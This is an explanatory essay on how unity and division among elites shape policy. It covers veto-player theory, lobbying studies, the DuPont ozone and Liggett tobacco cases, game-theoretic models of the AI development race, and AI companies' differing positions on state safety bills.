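Whether this elite has "won" also depends on what its members want, since a divided elite may grow richer and still fail to get the policies it most needs. Mizruchi and Hyman point out in *Elite fragmentation and the decline of the United States* (2014) that individual favours do not solve shared problems. Hersh similarly thinks that lobbying for narrow benefits can be a sign of weakness, because large companies would also gain from cheaper health care and better schools but have failed to get them. He cites a 2019 survey in which 74 per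 cent of business executives were dissatisfied with the federal government.

### Why blocking takes less unity than legislating

Favours and delay are easier to obtain than a major new law. The political scientist George Tsebelis explains why with his theory of *veto players*, whose agreement is needed to change policy. *Decision Making in Political Systems* distinguishes players who get their veto from the constitution, like an American president, from parties whose votes a government needs.

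Suppose the present pollution law scores 0 for strictness, and three veto players would ideally like laws that score 2, 5 and 9. Each will accept any law that is at least as close to its ideal as the present one. The player at 2 accepts anything from 0 to 4, because 4 is as far above its ideal as 0 is below it. The player at 5 accepts 0 to 10, and the player at 9 accepts 0 to 18. Only laws from 0 to 4 are acceptable to all three.

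If a fourth veto player wants a law at 0.5, the range shrinks to between 0 and 1. All four players want a stricter law, but they can agree on only a small change. When every player's ideal is above the status quo of 0, the range runs from 0 to 2*m*, where *m* is the ideal of the least demanding player. A fourth player at 7 would have made no difference, because the player at 2 already set the upper limit. If any player wanted a law even slightly weaker than the present one, no change could pass.

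Adding veto players either shrinks the range of possible laws or leaves it unchanged, and the range shrinks more if the new players' preferences are further from those of the others. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis calls the result policy stability, meaning that large changes to the status quo become harder.

Reformers therefore need much more unity than defenders of the present law. Even when every veto player wants change, the most reluctant one limits how strict a new law can be. If half of an industry lobbies for a bill and the other half lobbies equally hard against it, their efforts may cancel out, leaving the present law in place as the opponents wanted.

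Division inside a veto player can have the opposite effect. Suppose a legislative chamber decides by majority and has three parties of equal size, whose preferred laws are at 0.5, 4 and 6. Two of the parties will accept any law up to 8, so the chamber will too. If the party at 0.5 could make the others vote with it, the chamber would accept nothing above 1. Reformers should therefore hope for agreement between the institutions that hold vetoes and for independent voting inside any institution whose leaders oppose them.

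The status quo can also move. Suppose a court will impose a rule at 10 unless the legislature acts. The player who wants 9 now rejects anything below 8, while the players who want 0.5, 2 and 5 would accept almost any weaker rule. The possible laws now run from 8 to 10. The players who once blocked a strict law would now prefer a law at 8 to the court's rule, even though their ideal laws haven't changed.

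In real politics, veto players hide their preferences and trade support on one bill for support on another. Companies are not usually veto players, so their opposition matters only if they can persuade one. But the basic asymmetry holds despite these complications, and it also appears in the evidence on lobbying.

### What happens when interests lobby

Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington from 1999 to 2002 for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They found the issues by asking a sample of lobbyists what they had most recently worked on, and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. On about six in ten of the issues, policy had not changed at all after four years. When it did change, it usually changed substantially.

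Each side's resources were only weakly related to whether it won. One reason was that rich companies often fought other rich companies, with poorer groups as allies on both sides, so few of the contests set the rich against everyone else. Division among wealthy interests apparently stopped money from deciding these contests in any simple way.

Money may still influence policy. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy reflects earlier struggles, which the side with more resources may have won. If a wealthy industry wrote the rules twenty years ago, it has little left to ask for, so a study of proposed changes will mostly show it defending those rules. The sample also leaves out issues that no lobbyist was working on.

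In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), the political scientist Mark Smith studied issues between 1953 and 1996 on which business was united, which he identified from the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, a broad business association. He compared how Congress acted on these issues with public opinion and election results. Business tended to get its way when the public was sympathetic to it and voters had elected politicians who agreed with it. Its unity did not reliably overcome an unsympathetic public or unfavorable election results.

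Smith's explanation is salience, the amount of attention the public pays to an issue. Companies in very different industries unite mostly over broad questions, such as union rights or taxes on all firms. Voters notice these questions and parties fight elections over them, so politicians have strong reasons to follow public opinion. A rule that affects one company's tax bill draws no such attention, and the company may win easily without allies.

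So united business often loses because of the kind of issue that unites it. Unity may still help, since a divided business community might have lost by more. It may have helped defeat the labour bill in 1978, when business lobbied hard and together, but public opinion could also explain that result. In Hersh's account, public trust in government fell after Vietnam and Watergate, which made people more receptive to the complaint that regulation had gone too far.

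The best-known study of influence in American politics used a larger sample. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated the views of people at the median income and at the 90th percentile. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

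The government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when one in five affluent people favoured it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four in five did. The views of people on middle incomes made almost no difference once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and the positions of interest groups. The estimated chance of adoption also rose with interest group support, from 16 per cent when five groups strongly opposed a change and none supported it to 47 per cent when the groups were strongly in favour.

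The interest-group result is relevant to unity because Gilens and Page measured the balance between groups for and against each policy change. Groups that split evenly had a net score of about zero, which favored neither side. Affluent people, at the 90th percentile of income, are often comfortable professionals and managers, and they do not meet to agree on policy. If their shared opinions shaped what the government did, they had influence without acting together, as we would expect from Mizruchi and Chu's argument.

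Later researchers have questioned how much influence the affluent had. Reanalyses of the data, summarised by Hersh, found that the affluent and the middle class agree on policy about 90 per cent of the time. In one of them, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien counted 185 questions on which majorities of the two groups disagreed. The affluent got their way on 53 per cent of these and the middle class on 47 per cent. When two groups agree so often, it is hard to separate their influence statistically, and small errors in measuring one group's opinions can make that group appear to have no influence.

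Gilens and Page's whole model also explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Like Baumgartner and colleagues, they found a strong bias toward the status quo. Even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a new policy, the government adopted it only about 43 per cent of the time. Hersh notes that several scholars consider this bias, which affects rich and poor alike, more important than any gap between the classes.

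None of these studies could unite some elites, divide others, and compare the results. Case histories help because they show the order of events. If a split in an industry causes regulation, the split should come before the pressure that forces the industry to accept regulation.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont made about half of America's CFCs and a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were harmful, but spent the next decade arguing that the evidence was too weak. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Two years later DuPont and hundreds of other producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible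 CFC Policy to resist further limits.

In September 1986 the Alliance and DuPont announced that they would support some form of international limit. Large European producers still opposed deep cuts. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrialised countries to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. DuPont's break with the other producers may have made the treaty possible.

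But the pressure came first. The Natural Resources Defense Council had sued the Environmental Protection Agency in 1984 to make it regulate CFCs, and the settlement set a timetable for a decision in 1987. In 1985 governments adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer, and British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. By 1986, American producers had good reason to expect strict rules at home whatever they did, and an international agreement would at least bind their foreign competitors too. As in the example of the court that will impose a rule at 10, the companies had to compare an agreement with what would happen without one.

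DuPont's shift was also smaller than it looks in hindsight, because the company accepted a limit on CFCs but not their elimination. Within about two months the American government was proposing a near-total phase-out, well beyond what DuPont or the Alliance had endorsed. In early March 1988, almost six months after the signing, DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. The company announced later that month that it would stop making CFCs, after an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere.

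Commercial interest may have made this easier. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont saw a chance to replace a low-profit commodity with substitutes it was well placed to sell. But the substitutes cost more, so they needed regulation to create a market. DuPont had shelved most of its work on them around 1980, when the threat of regulation receded. The profit motive explains why DuPont adapted more readily than some competitors, but it explains the timing only in combination with the renewed threat of regulation.

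The split probably affected the treaty, because American negotiators could push Europe for cuts without their own largest producer insisting that any limit was unworkable. It may have strengthened the protocol or sped it up, but lawsuits, diplomacy and scientific findings had already created the conditions for DuPont to change its position.

### Liggett and the tobacco companies

American cigarette makers fought health lawsuits for four decades without paying a settlement. They coordinated their legal strategy, so each knew the others would not weaken its defence by admitting anything. Liggett, the smallest of the five major companies with about 2 per cent of the market, broke this arrangement in March 1996 by settling with five states and with lawyers representing a large class of smokers.

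A year later, Liggett settled with 22 states. It acknowledged that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive, and agreed to hand over internal documents, including records of meetings between the companies' lawyers. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds, the two largest companies, began direct talks with the states within weeks. In June 1997 the industry offered to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept federal regulation if Congress protected it from many future lawsuits.

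Here the split more plausibly had an effect, because it gave the states evidence and a cooperative witness. It also ended the industry's record of never settling. But the group was already in trouble when Liggett left it. Mississippi had sued in 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies' usual defence, that smokers had chosen to take the risk, was weaker in this case because taxpayers had made no such choice. Other states followed. Someone had leaked thousands of pages from another manufacturer, Brown & Williamson, and the Food and Drug Administration had announced in 1995 that it intended to regulate cigarettes.

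Liggett also had its own reasons to settle. It was financially weak, so a single large verdict could have destroyed it. In 1996 its controlling owner, Bennett LeBow, was also trying to win control of R.J. Reynolds's parent company, and he used the prospect of a settlement that might cover the larger firm to appeal to that company's shareholders. The states would probably have obtained much of the evidence without him, since Minnesota's lawsuit forced the companies to produce millions of pages of documents. Litigation pushed Liggett, the weakest company, to break with the others, and its departure then increased the pressure on them.

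The break did not produce a federal law. The Senate's version of the 1997 deal became more expensive and offered the companies less protection, so the companies withdrew their support and spent about $40 million on advertising against it. In June 1998 the bill's supporters won 57 votes to end debate, three fewer than they needed, and the bill died. That November the companies made a narrower agreement with 46 states, worth about $206 billion over 25 years, which restricted their advertising but left out federal regulation. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009. By then Philip Morris supported regulation, and its main rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect its lead in cigarette sales.

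## Why do actors with a shared concern fail to act together?

The tobacco companies kept a common front for four decades, partly because a settlement by any of them would have been public. AI companies have found it hard to act together even where their leaders say they agree. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination is so difficult.

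A coordination failure occurs when a group ends up with an outcome that is worse for every member than one they could have reached by acting together. Several different problems can cause this, and a solution to one may not help with another.

### Free riding

The economist Mancur Olson described the best-known of these problems, free riding, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When everyone in a group receives a benefit whether or not they contributed to it, each member is tempted to leave the work to the others. Olson therefore expected large groups to do little to advance their common interests.

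Suppose each of six AI companies could spend $10 million on safety research that all six can use. Each contribution produces benefits worth $30 million, which the companies share equally, so a contributor gets back only $5 million of its $10 million. If all six contribute, each receives $30 million and comes out $20 million ahead. But whatever the others do, each company is $5 million better off if it doesn't contribute.

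A company that expected more than a third of the benefit would pay for the research on its own. For this reason, Olson thought the largest member of a group often provides the shared benefit for the smaller ones too. Other groups need what he called selective incentives, which are rewards only for contributors or penalties only for free riders. For example, the six companies could give contributors the findings a year early.

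Olson was more hopeful about small groups, where each member gets a larger share of the benefit and the others notice if someone stops contributing. That seems encouraging for AI, because few companies can build the most capable models. But *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also counts universities, states and open-source developers, and concludes that nobody can coordinate them all. A deal among a few companies can achieve more the longer the others take to catch up.

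### When each would pause if it were sure of the rest

Sometimes a company holds back only because it doubts that the others will do their part. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story from Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare goes hungry.

Suppose two AI companies must each choose whether to pause or race. The table gives one company's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

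| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If both companies pause, neither gains by switching to racing alone. The same is true if both race, because a company that paused alone would see its payoff fall from 2 to 0. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, although both companies prefer the one in which they pause.

Let *p* be the probability that the other company pauses. Pausing gives 4*p* on average, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Pausing is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be more than two thirds. A company that is 60 per cent sure that its rival will pause will therefore race, even though it most wants a joint pause. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which tests AI models on the same four payoffs, calls the hare "risk-dominant",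 meaning that it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option.

The problem gets much harder with more companies. Suppose there are six, and the pause fails for everyone if any one of them races. If each of the other five pauses independently with probability *q*, all five pause with probability *q*⁵, which exceeds two thirds only if *q* is above about 0.92. If *q* is 0.9, the chance that all five pause is only 59 per cent, which is below two thirds, so the sixth company races. But companies that react to the same events don't decide independently, and the more closely their decisions move together, the lower *q* can be without the sixth company racing.

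Verification helps because a company loses less if it wrongly trusts a rival. If it could quickly detect that the rival was racing and resume racing too, pausing alone might give it a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0. It would then pause if it thought a single rival was more than one third likely to pause, or if it thought each of five rivals was about 80 per cent likely to. Enforcement isn't necessary, since no company wants to race while the others pause, but it can reassure companies that doubt their rivals will pause. Even without verification, a fine of 1 for racing would lower the threshold for a single rival from two thirds to one third.

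### When racing alone pays best

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, pausing still gives 4*p*, but racing gives 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Pausing would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Assurance no longer helps, because even a company that is certain its rival will pause gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. In this prisoner's dilemma, both companies race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would each get if both paused.

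The companies now need enforcement. A fine of more than 2 for racing makes pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. A fine between 1 and 2 turns the game back into a stag hunt. With a fine of 1.5, for example, a company pauses if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pause. Enforcement depends on verification, because nobody can fine a company for a violation that inspectors miss. If inspectors catch only half the violations, the fine has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

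Companies that face the same choice repeatedly can sometimes cooperate without an outside enforcer. Suppose each promises to pause until the other races, and then to race forever. A company that cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one, so the promises hold as long as each company values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But this fails if a single round of racing can win a permanent lead, which many people in AI expect.

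### Disputes over who bears the cost

Companies that all want to slow down may still disagree about the terms. The leading company would like everyone to freeze at their present level, which would preserve its lead. Its rivals would like a ceiling that lets them catch up first.

Suppose the freeze is worth 10 to the leader and 7 to the follower, the ceiling is worth 7 to the leader and 10 to the follower, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Each company prefers the other's terms to no deal, but each may hold out in the hope that the other gives in. The company that gets its way could pay the other 1.5, leaving both with 8.5.

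Actors with a shared concern could also look for a focal point, Thomas Schelling's term in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) for a solution that stands out, so that each side expects the other to expect it. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that frontier developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. A failed test would give the developers the same reason to stop at the same time.

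A focal point may be all the companies need in a battle of the sexes, because no company gains by departing from a plan the others are following. In a stag hunt, a focal point settles when to pause and what counts as pausing, but each company must still trust the others to do it. It doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that gains by racing while the others pause will still race on the agreed date.

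### What companies know about one another

Companies also have private information about their models, their finances and how much risk they will accept. A company may exaggerate its reluctance to accept a ceiling to get better terms. If two companies both do this, they may miss a deal that would have suited them.

Promises don't solve this problem, as the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. In the stag hunt above, a company that intends to race gets 3 if its rival pauses and 2 if its rival races. A company therefore wants its rival to pause whether or not it plans to pause itself, so it will promise to pause even if it intends to race.

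Opening a company to inspection is more convincing, because a company that meant to cheat would risk being caught. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access that employees have. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for others. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "great idea" and said his company would follow.

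Even accurate information may not be enough if the companies lack common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose two chief executives both fear a disaster, and each has learned of the other's fear from a mutual friend. Neither knows that the other has found out. Each thinks, "My rival still expects me to race, so my rival will race, so I must race too." Both then race, even though each knows that the other is worried.

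When actors don't know that others share their concern, the remedy is a public statement that everyone knows the others have read. Several such statements had appeared by September 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Altman and Elon Musk then joined Amodei in saying publicly that development needed to slow down. After that, ignorance of one another's concern could hardly explain any continued racing among the leaders. But they had learned only what their rivals thought, which is weaker evidence than seeing what their rivals did.

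An AI race can itself deprive rivals of information they need. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race promotes secrecy and makes it harder for competitors to cooperate on safety research.

### A model of the race

In the examples so far, the chance of disaster is only implicit in the payoffs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes it depend on how many precautions the competitors take.

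In this model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* measures enmity, from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means skill matters more than cutting corners.

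The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, two things happen:

1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*.
2. It adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*.

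The teams cut safety until the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is 1 or more, they take full precautions. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). With *μ* and the enmity *e* both at 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60 per cent for five.

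Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Teams know no one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows all capabilities | 42% | 67% |

When the teams know everything, the leader can see how far ahead it is and takes only as much care as its lead allows. If it leads by *Δ*, it chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. A close race is therefore dangerous even between very capable teams.

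Both results have exceptions. With *μ* at 1 and *e* at 0.5, two teams run a risk of 42 per cent if they know all capabilities and 56 per cent if each knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and *μ* is high, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

### Criticisms and later models

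In a LessWrong discussion of the model, *AI arms race*, a reader questioned the trade-off between speed and safety, suggesting that developers need some kinds of safety to make their systems work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that responsible practices attract staff, which pushes competitors to copy those practices. He runs one of the competitors, so he has an interest in this being true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, however, that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. Both effects probably exist, but a precaution that makes a company lose its lead is unlikely to help it recruit.

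How bad a disaster is compared with losing may matter more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with the highest enmity considers the two equally bad. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of a safe win, so catastrophe can be far worse than losing even if the winner takes everything. In its model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they consider catastrophe bad enough, but both race if they fear it less and are nearly level. There is also a range in which each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, as in a stag hunt. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

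In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) examine how companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more companies share the same total resources, they spend more on speed, and the risk rises. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects that reaching AGI would leave it worse off. Merging companies could therefore reduce the risk, although Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say only that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare.

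Armstrong and colleagues also let each team choose only once, so no team can see what a rival does and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, two companies develop their technology until they decide to stop for good. A company continues if, for example, another month of work would raise its profits by 3 per cent and add 2 percentage points to the risk of a disaster that wipes out those profits. Once the added risk is larger than the percentage gain in profits, it wants to stop if its rival will too. The companies never go beyond this point if each sees immediately when the other stops, but if they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes.

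Faster detection does not always help. When companies are unsure whether a rival is rational enough to ever stop, quick detection means each loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. This is another form of free riding, and it can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early. If detection becomes faster still, that equilibrium returns.

### Why hidden progress matters

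In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies choose their speed continuously, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, and disaster becomes possible when the leading company gets ahead of it. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research. A company's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's.

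Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − *g*. If both companies race, profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) than if both pace. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two numbers with a measure of the disaster risk from racing. When the risk is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race and prefer to do so. When it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, permanent racing by both is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while. Between the two, both pacing and both racing are possible outcomes, as in a stag hunt.

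With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at one half, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where the risk is 0.9 and one company has a small lead. If its rival will race whatever happens, the leader gets 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. So it races, for a gain of under 2 per cent, even though both companies would do better if they both paced.

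All this assumes that companies can see each other's progress, but a company can keep a new model secret for months. If safety advances half as fast as a racing company, a company that races in secret for six months while its rival keeps pace with safety gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. The rival may never recover it. In the middle range of risk, pacing becomes impossible once the delay in seeing a rival's progress exceeds a certain length, even though both companies prefer pacing. Long delays turn something like a stag hunt into something like a prisoner's dilemma. Embedded evaluators could reverse this change by revealing progress before a model's release.

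This is compatible with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues studied teams that could not respond to what they learned, and noted that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs. The two results also concern different kinds of knowledge. An evaluator could confirm that a company was keeping to a limit without telling its rivals exactly how close the race was.

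*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience for profits, the danger each company imposes on others, and competition between companies. Verification can help reduce the pressure from competition, but a company impatient for profits would hurry even without a rival.

### Which game does AI development resemble?

People who favour racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing in that form before arguing that racing is not in a country's own interest. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as warning that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. That may be right, but it does not show which game the countries are in, because pausing alone gives the worst payoff in both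 a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post, gives a threshold of risk above which each side would pause if it were sure the other would too. Suppose winning is worth *W*, a catastrophe is worth −*D*, a joint pause is worth 0, and whoever builds the AI causes a catastrophe with probability *p*. Building it alone is then worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is negative, and so worse than a joint pause, when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50 per cent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad.

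A reader of the post objected that the leaders who decide may not weigh the outcomes this way. A leader who hopes advanced AI will let them live far longer has much more to gain from winning, which raises the threshold.

The same calculation shows why danger alone may not stop a race. If a rival is going to build the AI anyway and is just as likely to cause a catastrophe, a company faces the same risk whether it races or not, so its choice depends only on who wins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model of a race between powers. The argument is weaker if one builder working alone would be more careful than two racing each other, because pausing would then reduce the risk even if the rival continued.

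Different parts of AI development may also correspond to different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, adopting safe practices to the stag hunt, and setting standards to games like the battle of the sexes.

Laboratory experiments can show how people behave under competitive pressure, but not what the real payoffs are. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on early habits, the opponent's actions and fear of falling behind, as well as their attitudes to risk. Even people who like taking risks might therefore develop more safely if they could verify that a rival was being careful.

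The best evidence would be how companies act when they can verify that their rivals have slowed down. If they slow down too, the stag hunt is the better description. If they speed up, the situation is probably a prisoner's dilemma. Racing when they can't verify what rivals are doing is weak evidence, because companies would do that in either game.

In both games, companies do better if an enforceable rule slows everyone. A company that opposes such a rule must either doubt that it would bind its rivals or prefer the race to a joint pause. If it prefers the race, more trust or inspections won't change its mind.

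Whether AI companies can act together may depend on what the rule would require. In November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But in the same essay he proposed legal speed limits. For companies that share this view, a speed limit could be a stag hunt, in which each would comply if good verification assured it that the others were complying. They would reject a complete halt even if every rival agreed to it.

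## Do AI companies act as one bloc?

A legal speed limit of the kind Amodei proposed would cost some companies far more than others, because they make their money in different ways. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to models that they run themselves. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run and modify a copy. Because these developers can't take the copies back, a law that made developers responsible for every later use of a model would threaten them most.

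Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, profits when its customers race each other and when it can sell abroad. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon buy those chips and rent out computing power. Venture capital firms own shares in many small companies that can't afford large legal departments. Banks and hospitals that use AI but don't develop it would rather developers pay for a model's faults.

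Investments make the divisions between AI companies less clear. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, so Google gains when Anthropic, one of its closest rivals, does well.

### Six views of AI policy

Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive at Harvard Kennedy School, has led the most systematic attempt to sort these interests. Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025), in *Governance at a Crossroads*, concluded that "no singular, unified tech industry exists". They based this on 49 confidential interviews, which Carvão, Ancheva and Atir (2025), in *AI at the Brink*, describe as half with members of Congress and their staff and half with AI industry leaders. They also analysed the 150 AI bills that members of Congress introduced in 2023 and 2024. From the industry interviews they drew six segments:

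- Accelerationists want fast development and little regulation. They include most venture capital firms.
- Responsible AI advocates want fair, transparent and accountable systems.
- Open AI innovators want developers to share models and data. (The name has nothing to do with the company OpenAI.)
- Safety advocates worry most about long-term and catastrophic risks.
- Public interest AI groups want AI to serve public welfare and social justice.
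- National security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset against foreign rivals.

The segments are points of view, not organised factions. They cover academics, charities and government agencies as well as companies, and Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word "industry" loosely. One company can belong to several segments. One interviewee, a researcher at a frontier AI company, described a split between idealistic staff who had joined before 2022 and later arrivals who had become very rich. The interviews are confidential, so outsiders can't check them, and the study is a working paper that has not been formally reviewed.

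The interviews also contain evidence of unity. Smaller companies largely followed the large ones on policy, some willingly and others because they felt they had no choice. The start-up chief executives said that start-ups often lacked the maturity and resources to contribute much to policy debates. Congress can therefore hear only a few voices from an industry with many different interests.

### What companies asked for in 2025

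In February 2025 the White House invited comments on a national plan for AI and received 10,068. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used an AI model to assign most of them up to two of the six views each. They discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or vague. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else. The researchers also read 45 comments closely.

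They found that companies broadly agreed on keeping America ahead in AI, building more infrastructure and regulating lightly, but disagreed about how to do this. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed. Microsoft and IBM argued that customers would not adopt AI unless they trusted it, and favoured voluntary standards. Anthropic wanted the government to require tests of powerful models if evidence showed that the models posed critical national security risks. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed complex compliance rules and wanted the law to punish people who misuse AI.

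Some of the labels may be unreliable. In a trial, two AI models agreed on a comment's outlook only about 85 per cent of the time, and even when they agreed, both could have been wrong. The model also had instructions to label a comment a national security hawk if it stressed American leadership in international competition. Virtually every company stressed this, so the label is weak evidence of what any of them wanted from defence policy. The 16 large companies also did not include Nvidia, which has the most at stake in chip exports.

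The comments themselves are better evidence than the labels, but they are wish lists. A company loses nothing by asking, and it doesn't have to say which request it would drop to get another. Disputes over actual bills are more informative.

### Three state safety bills

California's SB 1047 divided the industry most clearly. The final bill would have applied to developers of models that cost over $100 million to train. They would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

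Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill. After its sponsor, Scott Wiener, accepted many of them, Anthropic wrote in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill outright. So did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, some of which opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

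A year later, Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Unlike the earlier bill, it doesn't require audits or the ability to shut models down, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, while Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations opposed it. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead, but both OpenAI and Meta spoke well of the law after Newsom signed it.

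New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course within a year. The version legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. When she signed it in December, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support but still asked for a federal law.

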